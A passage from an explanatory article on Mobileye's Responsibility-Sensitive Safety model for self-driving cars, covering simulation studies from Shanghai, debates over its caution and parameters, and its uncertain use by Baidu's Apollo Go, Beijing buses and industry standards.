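| Measure | Against the human driver | Against cruise control alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 2.86 s longer | 0.94 s longer |
| Time spent at risk | 1.34 s shorter | 0.65 s shorter |
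| Time at risk, weighted by severity | 0.91 s² lower | 0.72 s² lower |

The time at risk is how long the time to collision is below a threshold. The last measure also counts how far the time to collision falls below that threshold.

The right-hand column shows how much RSS added to cruise control. RSS accounted for about a third of the gain in time to collision, and cruise control alone provided the rest. But RSS accounted for nearly four fifths of the improvement in the weighted measure, so it seems to have helped most when the cars were closest to crashing.

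### Following on the motorway

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, fitted RSS to recordings of cars following one another. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety in freeway car-following*, ran a larger test covering 6,146 cases of car-following on Shanghai motorways, 223 of which were near crashes.

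They considered the original formula too conservative and changed it. For the response time, the modified formula uses the rear car's acceleration from a moment earlier, or zero if the car was slowing down, instead of its highest acceleration. It also adds a fixed gap for cars standing still.

In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, with b_min at 4 m/s², the change would cut the safe distance from 40 m to 35 m plus the standstill gap. In the Shanghai cases, the modified controllers drove faster on average, accelerated more comfortably and left smaller gaps.

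But the shorter distance weakens the guarantee. The RSS proof requires that the car never accelerate harder than the formula assumes during the response time. A car that speeds up from a steady cruise before braking would need more room than the modified formula provides. The change also made the simulated cars' acceleration less stable, and the researchers had to adjust both controllers they were testing.

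They found that RSS reduced the severity of at least 80% of the 223 near crashes. An earlier conference version, *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (Hassanin, Wang and Wu, 2021), had put the share at 88%. For most events, the average minimum time to collision rose from 1.65 s to 4.08 s with one controller and from 1.53 s to 3.44 s with the other.

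These comparisons with humans probably make RSS look better than it is. The researchers chose the events because a human driver had come close to crashing, and another attentive human might well have done better in the same situation. The comparison with cruise control in the cut-in study is fairer because neither controller influenced the choice of events.

### Pedestrians

In *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment* (2023), Wang, Ye and colleagues extended the work to pedestrians. They found nearly 400 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians in 8,000 trips and simulated those in which the pedestrian was crossing, which were the most frequent and the most serious. RSS was safer than both the human drivers and automatic emergency braking, a common feature of new cars that brakes when a collision is imminent. It also gave the smoothest ride of the three, although it has a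 reputation for harsh braking.

The abstracts of the Shanghai papers report these effects but not the fitted values of ρ, b_min and b_max. A developer would need the full papers to reuse the calibration, and a regulator would need them to judge whether the values suit the rest of China.

### Is RSS too cautious, and are its parameters arbitrary?

Even researchers who favour RSS complain about its caution. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020), another team that included Wang and Wu, noted that its long following distances reduce the number of cars a road can carry. They kept the model but changed when it intervenes. In simulations of a lead car braking suddenly, a trigger that took the vehicles' intentions into account was about as safe as the original in most risky situations and allowed more efficient following.

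The other complaint is that the parameters are arbitrary, since RSS does not specify how hard a car in front might brake. The usual reply is that engineers can fit the values to local driving. Hasuo recommends different versions of the rules for different regions and driving cultures. Researchers have also fitted or analysed parameters for places other than Shanghai. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) used recordings from Los Angeles, and Strauss and Mitsch mention an analysis for German motorways.

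*SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting how other vehicles will move, estimates the limits on braking and acceleration from the recent movements of nearby vehicles, so the limits change with the traffic. It uses a response time of 0.8 s on highways. With that value instead of 0.5 s, the safe distance of 40 m becomes 50 m.

Fitting makes the parameters less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide how much caution is enough. In the pedestrian study, an algorithm searched for parameters that maximized the car's safety and minimized its conservatism. Because these aims conflict, this kind of search produces a range of good compromises, and the researchers must choose one. Researchers can use recordings to measure how often Shanghai drivers brake at more than 8 m/s², but that frequency doesn't determine how rare such braking must be before a self-driving car may ignore it.

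Changing road conditions are a harder problem. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the environment can put a car in an unsafe situation even when every vehicle has followed the RSS rules. Suppose the rear car in the example is keeping its 40 m when it reaches a patch of ice, where it can brake at only 2 m/s². The car in front has already crossed the ice and can still brake at 8 m/s². The safe distance is now about 96 m. To avoid being too close, the rear car would have to know about the ice in advance or always leave far more room than it normally needs, and recordings of ordinary driving would not help it much with either.

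Some engineers make RSS less cautious by treating its distance as a target. *Optimization of Adaptive Cruise Control Strategies Based on the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Model* (2025), from Chongqing Jiaotong University, describes a cruise control system that aims for the RSS distance but may give up some of it for comfort, so the RSS proof no longer applies. The researchers took key parameters from a car-following model calibrated on Shanghai drivers, tested 18 combinations of starting distance and speed in the CARLA simulator, and reported a safer and more comfortable ride.

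### Apollo Go

All of this took place in simulation. On real roads, the most important Chinese service is Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi business, which ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) describes as the country's largest.

Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities worldwide by October 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's quarterly results. Its vehicles drove about 34 million km in the third quarter and had covered more than 390 million km in total by the end of October. Not all of these cities have a passenger service. For instance, Apollo Go carries paying passengers without a driver in Shenzhen and Dubai but is still testing in London.

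At an average of 30 km/h, 390 million km is about 13 million hours of driving, or just over 1% of the billion hours it would take to prove safety by statistics alone.

It is not publicly known whether Apollo Go's cars check their planned movements against RSS. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), a long analysis of the service, doesn't mention RSS, but it is about costs and passenger numbers, so the omission is weak evidence. Baidu's own safety documents from 2025 and 2026 would be better evidence, but it is unconfirmed whether they name RSS or another safety layer. Intel said in 2018 that Baidu planned to include RSS in Apollo Pilot, the commercial version for carmakers, but there is no confirmation that it ever shipped with RSS.

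The service's safety record does not show whether it uses RSS either. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said at an APEC meeting in November 2026 that Apollo Go was about ten times as safe as human drivers (Gasgoo, 2026). A fleet could achieve that with RSS, another safety layer or a very good planner.

The service's most visible failure in 2026 is also weak evidence about RSS. In late March, a number of Apollo Go cars stopped abnormally in Wuhan, and the service suspended paid rides across the city. According to Huxiu, some areas reopened after months of corrective work, and in November the company was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a gradual return to commercial service. RSS would not have prevented the cars from stopping in the road. A stationary car needs almost no gap in front of it, so it can satisfy RSS's rule on following distance while blocking traffic.

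### The Beijing buses

In January 2019 Intel announced that a fleet Mobileye planned with Beijing Public Transport, the city's public bus operator, would use RSS. The operator ran 26,363 buses at the end of 2017.

Intel's *Mobileye, Beijing Public Transport and Beijing Beytai collaborate to bring autonomy* (2019), published a day earlier, described the companies only as "exploring a collaboration". VentureBeat reported at the time that they planned to use Mobileye's complete self-driving system, which included RSS. Xinhua's *Beijing plans to launch self-driving buses in 2022* (2019) gave 2022 as the earliest date for trial runs in high-tech industrial parks and on sightseeing routes.

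There appears to be no later announcement that the plan was launched or cancelled. But the bus operator later tested a self-driving bus with another supplier, the Chinese company QCraft, which provided the entire driving system. In October 2023, the operator and its partners received the first licence in Beijing to test large self-driving buses on public roads, according to China Daily's *The dawn of autonomous public transport* (2023).

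Since this was the first such licence, no large bus with Mobileye's system can have had one in 2022. Tang (2019) reported in *Beijing Transit to Use Mobileye's Safety Alert, Autonomous Driving Systems* that road tests would begin only after the operator had a licence. The plan for large buses on public roads therefore missed its date. Mobileye could still have run smaller vehicles, or tested on private roads inside an industrial park, without any public record of it.

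This is evidence that one planned use of RSS did not happen on schedule, whereas for Apollo Go there is no public evidence either way. Beijing's self-driving buses may use RSS anyway, because QCraft could have built the published formulas into its own system.

Mobileye had a simpler product on some of Beijing's suburban bus lines in 2019. Tang describes it as an alert system that warns drivers about speeding and illegal lane changes. It leaves the driving to a person, so its presence is not evidence that RSS was controlling buses.

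### Uptake outside China

The pattern is similar in other countries, where endorsements, standards and code are much easier to find than cars that demonstrably obey RSS.

The French car-parts supplier Valeo endorsed the model in January 2019. It agreed to help draft safety frameworks and standards in Europe, the United States and China, and to fund public research on RSS. The published terms did not commit Valeo to using RSS in a product.

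Later that year Baidu was among the 11 companies, including Intel, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, that published "Safety First for Automated Driving", a paper on how to design and test self-driving cars. Its material on planning includes RSS. This was a further endorsement by Baidu, and more considered than a news conference, but it did not commit Baidu to using the model in its own cars. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the paper as a technical report, which Mobileye called a first step towards a standard.

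Jack Weast of Intel chaired the IEEE 2846 working group, whose members included Google, Nvidia and Uber. The project started as "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making", but the group published the finished standard as "Assumptions in Models for Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior". The standard kept the idea that a safety model needs explicit assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it does not require companies to use the RSS formulas.

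RSS also appears in two widely used open-source projects. Autoware, a self-driving platform, uses a version of the following-distance formula in its cruise planner to help choose the gap, whereas Mobileye's design has a separate layer that checks the planner afterwards. The CARLA simulator has an RSS "sensor" built on Intel's library. According to CARLA's *RSS Sensor* documentation, the feature passes the library's limits to a simulated vehicle's controls, so users can study RSS without writing their own code. The documentation describes the feature as a work in progress and available only on Linux.

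The clearest case of RSS in a real vehicle is Mobileye's self-driving car. Strauss and Mitsch report that the company deployed the model as the basis for the car. It is unconfirmed whether the products Mobileye sells in China also use RSS to limit how the car drives.
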